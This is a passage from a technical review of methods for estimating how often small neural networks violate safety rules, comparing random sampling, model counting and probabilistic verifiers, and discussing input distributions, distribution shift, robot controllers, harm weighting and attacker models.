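### How many samples does a rate require?

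If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations among N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. An engineer who sees no violations in N samples can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. For the 48,842 census records, this bound would be 0.006%.

To estimate the rate p at which the network breaks the rule, the engineer can keep drawing inputs until it has broken the rule ten times, which takes about 10/p samples. The estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of p about 93% of the time. The times below assume a million runs per second, which should be achievable for networks as small as those in the NPAQ benchmark.

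| Violation rate p | Samples without a violation to show that the rate is below p | Samples to estimate p within a factor of 1.8 | Time for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 10^-20 | 3 × 10^20 | 10^21 | 32 million years |

Engineers usually run out of real data long before they run out of computing time, since few have three billion recorded inputs. To estimate very low rates, they have to draw samples from an input model, so the result depends on that model just as a weighted count does. But sampling restricts the choice of model far less than weighted counting does. A large tilt causes no difficulty, and correlated bits are no harder to handle than independent ones.

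### Where counting starts to pay

The time needed for sampling grows in proportion to 1/p, but Baluta and colleagues found that the share of inputs satisfying the property did not significantly affect NPAQ's running time. Counting is therefore faster once violations are rare enough, and how rare depends on how long the count takes. At a million runs per second, 20 minutes of sampling is enough to estimate a rate of about 10^-8, and 24 hours, NPAQ's time limit, is enough for about 10^-10.

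The percentages NPAQ reported are far above these rates. For the census network with blocks of 50 and 20 neurons, NPAQ took 16 to 20 minutes per formula to find how often changing an attribute raised the predicted income, and the answers were between 4% and 19%. Between 50 and 250 random valid records would have given similarly reliable estimates. When Baluta and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 10%, the count for marital status took 8.8 hours. About 4,200 random records would meet the same tolerance with the same confidence. Estimating the smallest fraction in the trojan study, 0.15%, would take about 6,700 random images with the trigger.

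The robustness formulas can be counted exactly by running the network on every perturbed image. Only about 79 million images lie within five flips of a 100-pixel image, though Baluta and colleagues consider them too numerous to check one by one. A program that ran the network 1,000 times per second would check them all in 22 hours, which is within NPAQ's time limit. At a million runs per second, it would take 80 seconds. The program could also add up any weights on the images with almost no extra computation. These formulas accounted for 26 of NPAQ's 31 timeouts.

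Checking every image becomes impractical for larger inputs. With 784 pixels, about 2.4 trillion images are exactly five flips away, and checking them all at a million per second would take four weeks. Random sampling within the shell is simpler, unless violations are extremely rare.

### Do very rare violations matter?

Baluta and colleagues considered random sampling and rejected it because its estimates are reliable only for events that are likely enough. If exactly one of the 2^100 possible images breaks a rule, random sampling will practically never find it. A counter's satisfiability solver may find it quickly, because the solver uses the formula to direct its search instead of trying random inputs. Baluta and colleagues object that even specialized samplers for rare events don't guarantee accuracy.

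The argument is correct, because a fast sampling method with a relative guarantee for every formula could also determine whether a formula has any solution, which computer scientists believe no fast method can do in general. But the argument matters in practice only if someone needs to know such low rates.

A handful of real inputs may reveal a violation that is rare only under the uniform distribution, as with the network that fails on all images with few lit pixels. A violation that has probability 10^-20 in deployment is unlikely ever to be seen, since even a system that processed a billion inputs per second for a century would have only about a 3% chance of encountering one.

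Rates around 10^-9 are harder to dismiss, because some safety standards require failure rates of that order per hour of operation. A counter could help compute such rates, but the error in the input model is likely to be far larger than the rate. Sampling from the same model has the same weakness.

Some probabilities, such as those in the DeWeight experiments, are tiny only because of how the question is posed. An engineer who wants the violation rate near a test image can sample its neighbourhood directly.

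Rare violations matter when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker may need only one that works. The useful question is then whether any violation exists, which a solver can answer without counting. Sampling cannot prove that there are none. Rare violations also matter when the goal is to count them, as with the keys that fit a locked circuit.

### Verifiers that take a distribution as an input

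Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a sampling toolbox that accepts any distribution the user can draw from. It offers two ways to choose the number of samples. One guarantees that the estimated probability is within an absolute error a of the true one with confidence 1 − β. It requires

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2a²).

The other checks whether the violation probability is at most Δ. If all N outputs are safe, the answer is yes with confidence 1 − β, provided that

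N ≥ 1.58 × (ln(1/β) + 1) / Δ.

If some outputs are unsafe, the tool calculates how far the safe region would have to expand to include them.

One test used a network with two layers of ten neurons and four inputs drawn from a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that it has no mean. To check a violation limit of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence, the absolute-error method needed 3,800,452 samples and the other method needed 12,510. The calculation behind the 3/N rule needs about 6,900 for the same confidence. The absolute-error method is especially inefficient for rare events. Setting a to 10^-6 would take 3.8 trillion samples, while 10 million are enough to estimate a rate of 10^-6 within a factor of 1.8.

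Sampling is also less attractive when each run is slow. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway using TaxiNet, a network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. With noise on the images, the aircraft did not meet the requirement of ending up within one metre of the centre line with 90% probability. The 381 simulations took two hours. At that speed, estimating a rate of 10^-3 would take more than two days.

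Other verifiers try to prove bounds on the probability. ProbStar takes a Gaussian distribution restricted to a bounded region and traces the region through the network symbolically. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the input space into boxes, called hulls. The method uses sampled points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs to choose where to cut, then uses an existing verifier, CROWN, to try to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

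The Gaussian probability of a box is easy to compute. Adding the probabilities of the safe boxes gives a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and subtracting the probabilities of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound. The method repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box. It resembles weighted counting but uses boxes instead of bit patterns.

Li and colleagues compared the two tools on nine networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark. Their tool's intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. Their tool was also faster, taking 47 seconds to 6.4 minutes, although it ran on a graphics processor and ProbStar did not. ProbStar's upper limit on safety was never higher than their tool's on any of the nine networks, so combining the better limit from each tool would give an even narrower interval.

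The narrowest interval put the probability of safe behaviour between 98.5% and 100%. Sampling about 85,000 random inputs would give an equally narrow interval with 99.99% confidence, probably within seconds. The proof removes the remaining 0.01% chance of error, but it doesn't establish that the violation rate is below 1.5%.

More inputs make the intervals wider. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the new method's intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as inputs are added, so the method seems impractical for a 100-pixel image.

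*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem by neuron instead of dividing the input space. It is designed mainly for ReLU networks, in which a neuron outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The tool considers these two cases separately for one neuron after another. Once it has fixed enough neurons, the network is linear within each combination of cases, and the safety condition becomes a set of linear inequalities. The tool can then calculate or estimate the probability that they hold. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method always gives the correct answer for ReLU networks if these probabilities are exact.

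They tested whether a classifier's answer would stay the same with at least 95% probability under small Gaussian noise. With a limit of two minutes per problem, the better version of their tool solved 57% of the problems for an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. It solved all the problems for a network with the same hidden layers trained on small colour photographs.

Exact probabilities took too long to calculate with so many inputs, so the tool estimated them from random samples. Its answers had more than 99.99% confidence in nearly all cases, but direct sampling provides the same kind of statistical guarantee. If a network correctly classified all 180 noisy copies in a sample, that would establish the 95% requirement with 99.99% confidence. Direct sampling needs many more copies when the true probability is close to 95%.

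Results from different studies are hard to compare. An older method that divides the input space solved 92% of the ACAS Xu problems posed by Wang and Tsiotras, while their tool solved 48%. Li and colleagues ran a basic version of the same method, but it timed out after two hours on all nine networks. They wanted a narrow interval for the probability, which can be much harder to obtain than a yes-or-no answer about a threshold.

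### When the distribution is only partly known

ProbStar, BaB-prob and the hull method each require one exact distribution. A probability box instead sets upper and lower limits on the probability that an input is at or below each value, and includes every distribution within those limits. For a single bit, the box is a range for the probability that the bit is on.

If the inputs to the three-input network from the first section are independent, the violation probability is (1 − p1) × p2 × p3, where p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities that the inputs are on. If the engineer knows only that each of these is between 0.4 and 0.6, the violation probability is between 0.4³ and 0.6³, or 6.4% and 21.6%. This range is more useful than a figure of 12.5% that depends on every input probability being exactly one half.

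An earlier method propagated such boxes through ReLU networks and produced guaranteed but overly wide bounds. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) instead propagate samples through the network, and prove error bounds that hold if the samples cover the box densely enough. Their method can also help show how much of the earlier bounds' width was unnecessary. But separate boxes for each input don't describe how the inputs depend on one another, which was also the main defect of independent weights.

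| Tool or method | Distributions it accepts | Guarantee | Networks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVER | Any that the user can sample | Statistical | Small ReLU network, MNIST classifier, TaxiNet |
| ProbStar | Gaussian within a bounded region | Proved interval | ACAS Xu (5 inputs, 300 neurons), rocket controller (9 inputs, 100 neurons) |
| Probabilistic hulls | Gaussian | Proved interval | The same, plus ACAS Xu networks with smooth activations |
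| BaB-prob | Any in principle, Gaussian in the tests | Proved in theory, statistical in the tests | Up to 3,072 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Probability boxes | Sets of distributions | Proved error limits for dense enough samples | ACAS Xu |

None of these tests included a BNN. SAVER should work on a BNN unchanged because it only runs the network, but ProbStar handles only ReLU networks. Like weighted model integration, most of these methods are designed for real-valued inputs. For a BNN small enough to run millions of times, direct sampling is easier.

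### Learned generators as the input space

A Gaussian can describe noise around one image, but not the distribution of all images. Verifiers can use a learned generator to model that distribution. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues attached a generator to the front of the network they wanted to check. Most of their generators were decoders from variational autoencoders, which turn a short list of random numbers into an image. Existing tools could then search over these numbers instead of pixels.

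The study trained 93 generative models and used seven tools, four that only search for violations and three verifiers that can also prove there are none. For a classifier of clothing images, the violations found without a generator mostly looked like noise, while many of those found with one resembled boots, trousers or sandals. The median score for similarity to the training data rose from below 0.1 without a generator to above 0.6 with one.

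One of the search tools, run without a generator, found violations of all ten rules in a drone-steering network with over 475,000 neurons. It found violations of six rules when it used an autoencoder as the generator, and of two when it used another type of generator. The network may obey the remaining rules on realistic images, or the generators may be unable to produce the realistic images that break them.

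One verifier proved 25 clothing problems with a generator, but no verifier proved any without a generator. Each tool ran five times on each of 20 rules, so the 25 proofs may be five rules proved in every run. The generator had to be tiny for the verifiers to handle it, with 24 hidden neurons and two random numbers as input.

The proofs allowed each random number to lie up to three standard deviations from its mean, so they covered about 99.5% of this generator's output. With the 512 random numbers used for the drone images, the same limit would cover only 25%.

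Covering all of the generator's output doesn't mean covering real images. The generator takes only two numbers as input, so its images lie on a two-dimensional surface in the space of 784-pixel images, and hardly any real image lies exactly on that surface. To apply the proof to real clothes, an engineer would have to show that each real image is close to a generated one and that the network treats both alike. Toledo and colleagues say further studies are needed to guarantee that the generator represents real inputs faithfully.

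*VeriFlow* (2026) avoids the problem of a thin surface by using a flow, an invertible generator that matches every image to exactly one list of latent numbers, with as many numbers as pixels. The flow also stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable latent points correspond to the images that are most typical under the flow. A limit on the sum of the latent numbers' absolute values therefore selects these images, and verifiers can handle the limit as a set of linear constraints. To cover 90% of real images, the user adjusts the limit until 90% of a held-out set falls inside it.

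The paper reports how well the flow fits images of handwritten digits. For zeros, the distances of real images' latent points from the centre had nearly the right distribution, and the cumulative probabilities differed by at most 3.75 percentage points. But the directions of these points were wrong, and only about half of the 784 latent dimensions passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common. The selected region therefore probably contains many images that don't look like zeros. A proof over this region is still valid, though it covers more than necessary, but a verifier may report irrelevant violations.

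In the main experiment, a verifier proved in 3.7 seconds that tiny changes could not alter a small classifier's answer for any image in a region. Checking about 170 images one at a time took just as long. But the verifier behaved erratically when the experiment combined several networks, so the region was only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region. A proof for the full region could take much longer.

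If such a proof succeeds, it requires less trust in the generator than the method of Toledo and colleagues. Even if the flow models the data poorly, the violation rate is at most the share of real inputs outside the proved region C. However, the engineer needs a sample of real inputs to estimate that share, and checking the rule directly on the same sample gives a limit at least as low, because every violation in it must lie outside C. If all 10,000 inputs in a sample lie inside C, both methods limit the violation rate to about 0.03% at 95% confidence.

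The *VeriFlow* paper argues that a successful proof always establishes more than an empirical check, because it also covers infinitely many variants of the data. Covering these variants doesn't lower the limit on the violation rate, but the proof remains valid if the distribution changes within C. A proof can also save time when checking the rule on a single input is slow, as it is for robustness.

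## What more is needed before a violation fraction says anything about deployment risk?

Suppose a counter or a sampler puts the violation probability under an input model at one in a million. If the network handles a million inputs a day, the operator can expect about one violation a day and judge the risk from the harm that a violation does. This calculation relies on five assumptions:

1. The input model matches the inputs that the network receives now.
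2. It will still match them after conditions change.
3. Successive inputs are independent enough for the daily average to describe a typical day.
4. All violations do about the same harm, or the engineer has weighted them by harm.
5. Nobody chooses inputs to make the network fail.

### Operational profiles

Reliability engineers studied the first assumption long before anyone counted violations in neural networks. They call the distribution of inputs a program receives in use its operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) credit the idea to Musa's 1993 work in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*.

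Even so, one part of the field, probabilistic symbolic execution, started from uniform inputs, as NPAQ did. It finds the condition that an input must meet to follow each path through a program. As *MCPA* (2019) describes, a model counter then counts the inputs that meet this condition, and dividing by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of the path. The 2020 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives an example in which a whole number n between 21 and 50 reaches a branch that requires n to be above 40. Ten of the 30 values qualify, so the uniform probability is 1/3. If each value is 10% less likely than the one before, the probability is 8%.

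Some program paths are too complicated to analyse fully. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes a tool that labels each path as success, failure or, if the analysis is incomplete, grey. The failure probability lies between the total probability of the failing paths and the total probability of the failing and grey paths together.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, narrow this range by sampling inside the unresolved regions. In one of their examples, a safety monitor mostly receives small numbers and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which have a probability of 0.57%. Their tool, DiSE, proves with one solver call that the monitor handles all smaller inputs correctly, then samples only from the rest. If 17 million runs there produce no failure, the overall failure rate is below 10^-9 with 95% confidence. Plain sampling would need three billion runs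 to show the same. An engineer could do this for a BNN by proving a violation count of zero over one region and sampling from the input model outside it.

DiSE found the exact rate for 59 of 126 programs from a verification competition, compared with 51 for a purely symbolic method. But the competition doesn't supply operational profiles, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that every input was an independent number from 0 to 99, with each value 10% less likely than the one before. The rates are exact under this assumption, but they don't describe anyone's actual use of the programs.

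### Local robustness weighted by a profile

Zhao and colleagues apply a profile to neural-network classifiers. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the share λi of each cell that the network misclassifies, and weight it by the probability Opi that an input falls into that cell:

failure probability = Op1 × λ1 + … + Opm × λm.

The cells are smaller than the shortest distance between recorded examples of different classes, so a single label should be correct throughout each cell. Zhao and colleagues estimate the profile by spreading the probability of each recorded input smoothly over nearby inputs, but they still give inputs within a cell equal weight.

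The table compares the result with a plain average over the cells. In the first task, a network classifies points in a square that Zhao and colleagues divided into 62,500 cells. CIFAR10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Task | Test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
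| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Equal weights understate the error in the first task, because the network tends to fail near the boundary between classes, where inputs are common. For MNIST, equal weights overstate the error almost threefold. The MNIST figures are rough, because Zhao and colleagues defined the cells on images compressed to eight dimensions and evaluated only the 170,000 most probable cells.

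Their confidence limits also seem too tight. For the points in the square, they report an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence. This limit is the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance, but their formula requires 1.96 standard deviations. If the variance is right, the limit should be about 0.88%.

Zhao and colleagues take the profile from the available dataset but warn that it may be wrong. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples for every class, while some classes may be much more common in use. An operator can instead estimate the profile from records of real inputs, since this doesn't require labels.

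### How much can a rate grow when conditions change?

A new lens, a different season or a new group of applicants can change the inputs after the engineer has fitted the input model M. Let D be the new distribution and p = M(V) the violation probability under the model. The violation probability under D can exceed p by at most the statistical distance between M and D, but this bound is of little use when p is tiny, because the distance can be much larger than p.

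A limit that shrinks with p comes from the ratio L(x) = D(x)/M(x), which is 1 for every input if nothing has changed. Let χ², the chi-squared divergence, be the average of (L(x) − 1)² under M. The change in the violation probability is

D(V) − p = the average under M of (L(x) − 1) × (v(x) − p),

where v(x) is 1 for inputs in V and 0 for all others. (Subtracting p makes no difference, because L(x) − 1 averages to zero.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of v(x) − p is p(1 − p), so

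D(V) ≤ p + √(χ² × p × (1 − p)).

Suppose each of 100 independent pixels is lit with probability 0.2, and a slightly longer exposure raises this to 0.22. Each pixel multiplies 1 + χ² by 1.0025, so χ² is 1.0025^100 − 1, or about 0.28. If the network fails on all images with at least 41 lit pixels, its failure rate rises from 1.3 to 15.4 in a million. The formula allows a rate of up to about 600 in a million. The statistical distance of 0.19 would, on its own, allow a rate of up to about 19%.

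Under the longer exposure, no other violation set with the same initial probability would become more than twelve times as likely. The formula gives a higher limit because it covers every change in distribution with the same χ², including one that puts as much of the extra probability as possible on V. For small p, the limit is roughly proportional to the square root of p, so the probability of rare violations can grow by a larger factor than that of common ones.

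The engineer has to assume a value for χ² in advance, and the formula gives no limit if D can produce an input that has zero probability under M. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes. These measures can reveal a change soon after it happens, but the original guarantee doesn't cover failures between the change and its detection.

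### Do violations come singly or in runs?

The expected number of violations is the number of inputs times the violation probability, even if the inputs are not independent. But how the violations are spread over time depends on whether the inputs are independent, and Zhao and colleagues assume that successive inputs are.

Suppose a network receives 1,000 inputs a day and violates a rule with probability 10^-4, an average of one violation every ten days. If the inputs are independent, about 9.5% of days have at least one violation. If violations come in runs of 100, as they might when a camera films the same road sign for 100 frames, only about one day in 1,000 has a violation.

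If a system can tolerate a single wrong answer, consecutive errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. Suppose each frame has a 10^-4 probability of error and the system takes the majority answer from three frames. It fails with probability about 3 × 10^-8 if the errors are independent. If all three frames are always right or wrong together, it fails with probability 10^-4, over 3,000 times as often.

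Adding a second network as a backup raises the same issue. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn measured how much an attacker would have to change each image to fool a network. Images that needed only a small change to fool one network generally needed only a small change to fool others. Multiplying the two networks' failure rates would therefore probably make the pair look safer than it is.

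### Violation rates for robot controllers

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions, such as a robot's movements. Each action affects the robot's next sensor readings, so the network partly determines its own input distribution. Two controllers can therefore have different input distributions even in the same room.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) introduced the violation rate for deep reinforcement learning controllers in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. An engineer writes a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, don't go forward". The "if" part defines a region of inputs, and the violation rate is the share of that region in which the network breaks the rule. Corsi and colleagues state that the violation rate is not the true probability of a violation, because some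 states are more likely than others. They use it to choose between controllers that earn similar rewards. In one navigation task, the rate rose late in training because the robot had started taking shorter paths close to obstacles, though it still reached its targets.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, claim more for the rate. They define the problem of counting violations for networks with real-valued weights, and argue that the resulting rate can rank networks by safety and estimate the probability of an unsafe action. But they count only over the region P to which the rule applies, with equal weight everywhere in it. The violation probability in use is

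D(V) = D(P) × D(V given P).

The violation rate leaves out the first factor and replaces the second with a uniform fraction.

The approximate counter CountingProVe samples violating inputs and cuts the region at their median, so that each part contains about half of the violations. It keeps one part at random and repeats this until an exact method can count the violations that remain, then doubles that count once for each cut. It makes 350 such estimates, lowers each by 1.4%, and reports the smallest. The smallest exceeds the true count only if all 350 do. Each does so with probability at most 2^-0.02, so all 350 do with probability at most 2^-7, or 0.8%. The reported number is therefore a lower limit on the violation count with more than 99% confidence. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper limit.

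Marzari and colleagues report such intervals for how often five ACAS Xu networks violate a rule about distant, slower aircraft. Each interval took about four hours to compute. The one with the highest lower limit runs from 2.35% to 5.22%, but all five include the range from 2.35% to 3.43%, so they don't show which of any two networks has the lower violation rate.

### Do these rates agree with observed failures?

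The best support for ranking controllers this way comes from Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. They trained simulated robots with four methods and tested them in an environment the robots had not seen. The cost in the table reflects the number of collisions.

| Training method | Mean cost | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|
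| No penalty | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| Penalty for collisions | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Limit on collisions | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Penalty for the violation rate | 17.9 | 18.8 |

Both columns put the methods in the same order, although the last two are too close to tell apart. However, the violation figures don't appear to be uniform counts over fixed regions. During training, the program sampled inputs around risky states the robot had visited and added a new region after a collision. If the test figures come from the same procedure, a robot that often reached risky states would tend to score badly in both columns.

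Marchesini and colleagues also computed formal rates over fixed regions, and these distinguished the methods less well. In the environment with fixed obstacles, robots trained without a penalty collided more than robots trained with a limit on collisions, but their average violation rates over three rules were almost the same, at 41% and 40%. In the region for the rule about an obstacle in front, each of the other ten distance readings can take any value independently, although neighbouring readings in a real room are usually similar.

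Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct comparison in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 25 controllers to move around a grid without hitting obstacles and let each take about 120,000 actions. None collided. The violation rates under a uniform distribution, averaged over groups of five controllers, were between 0.05% and 0.09%. If the controllers had met the counted states as often as that distribution implies, each would have had roughly 60 to 110 collisions. The rule applies only next to an obstacle, but even if the controllers were next to one for just one action in ten, each should have had at least six collisions.

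Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, compared the states that would cause violations with the states that a simulated surgical robot visited in 1,000 episodes, and also found little overlap. They call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That fits their simulation and the grid experiment but isn't true in general, because a controller could spend most of its time in the small part of a region where it breaks the rule.

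All of these comparisons use simulations. No study appears to have compared violation rates with failures recorded during the operation of real robots.

A list of safe regions may be more useful than a rate, because an engineer can check how often real states fall inside them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, produce such a list by testing random inputs from each region. If about 6,900 inputs all pass, they can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.9% of the region is safe. But this share is again measured under a uniform distribution, so the remaining 0.1% could contain the states that the robot visits most.

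### Weighting violations by harm

If h(x) is the harm from a violation on input x, the expected harm per input is the sum of D(x) × h(x) over V. When harm depends only on which rule the network breaks, the engineer can compute a violation probability for each rule, multiply it by that rule's harm and add the results.

The surgical robot shows how much this can matter. It pulls fatty tissue aside to expose a kidney tumour, and 11 rules keep its arm away from other parts of the body. A controller trained on all the rules has an average violation rate of 3.07%. The rate is 24.4% for the rule that protects the side where the spine is, 9.4% for another rule and zero for the other nine.

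Pore and colleagues trained another controller on only three of the rules. Its average rate is much higher, at 14.52%, but it never breaks the rule that protects the spine. If breaking that rule does more than about six times as much harm as breaking any other, the second controller has the lower harm-weighted rate. A model counter can't supply weights for the rules, and Pore and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the surgery to set them in future work.

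### Blind and guided attackers

If an attacker sends random bit patterns to a network, the uniform distribution is the actual input distribution. Each try succeeds with probability u, so the attacker needs 1/u tries on average. At a million tries per second, this takes 17 minutes if u is 10^-9 and about three million years if u is 10^-20. An operator who limits the number of queries can use u to calculate how much protection the limit provides.

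This only works if the attacker can set every bit and has no better strategy than random guessing. An attacker who starts from realistic images faces a different rate. The trojaned network reacted to its trigger on 0.19% of all images but on 77.7% of the digit images in the test set, so an attacker would need about 530 tries with random images but only one or two with digits.

A guided attacker uses the network's structure or its earlier outputs to choose what to try next. A satisfiability solver may find violations too rare for blind search to find, and ApproxMC's solver has already found some by the time it reports a nonzero count. An attacker with a copy of the network can run the same program, so a small u does not guarantee that a guided attack takes much effort.

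In the grid experiment, ordinary runs never led to a collision, but a formal search found inputs on which the controllers would move into an obstacle. When Corsi and colleagues started the controllers near those inputs, the collision rate rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%.

To rule out a guided attack, the engineer needs a count of zero over every input the attacker can produce. If the attacker can flip only a few pixels of a real image, the engineer needs a separate count for each image, and the useful rate is the share of real images with at least one violation within the allowed number of flips. For one network in *BDD4BNN*, eight of ten test images had no violations within six flips, so an attacker limited to six flips could succeed on at most two of the ten.
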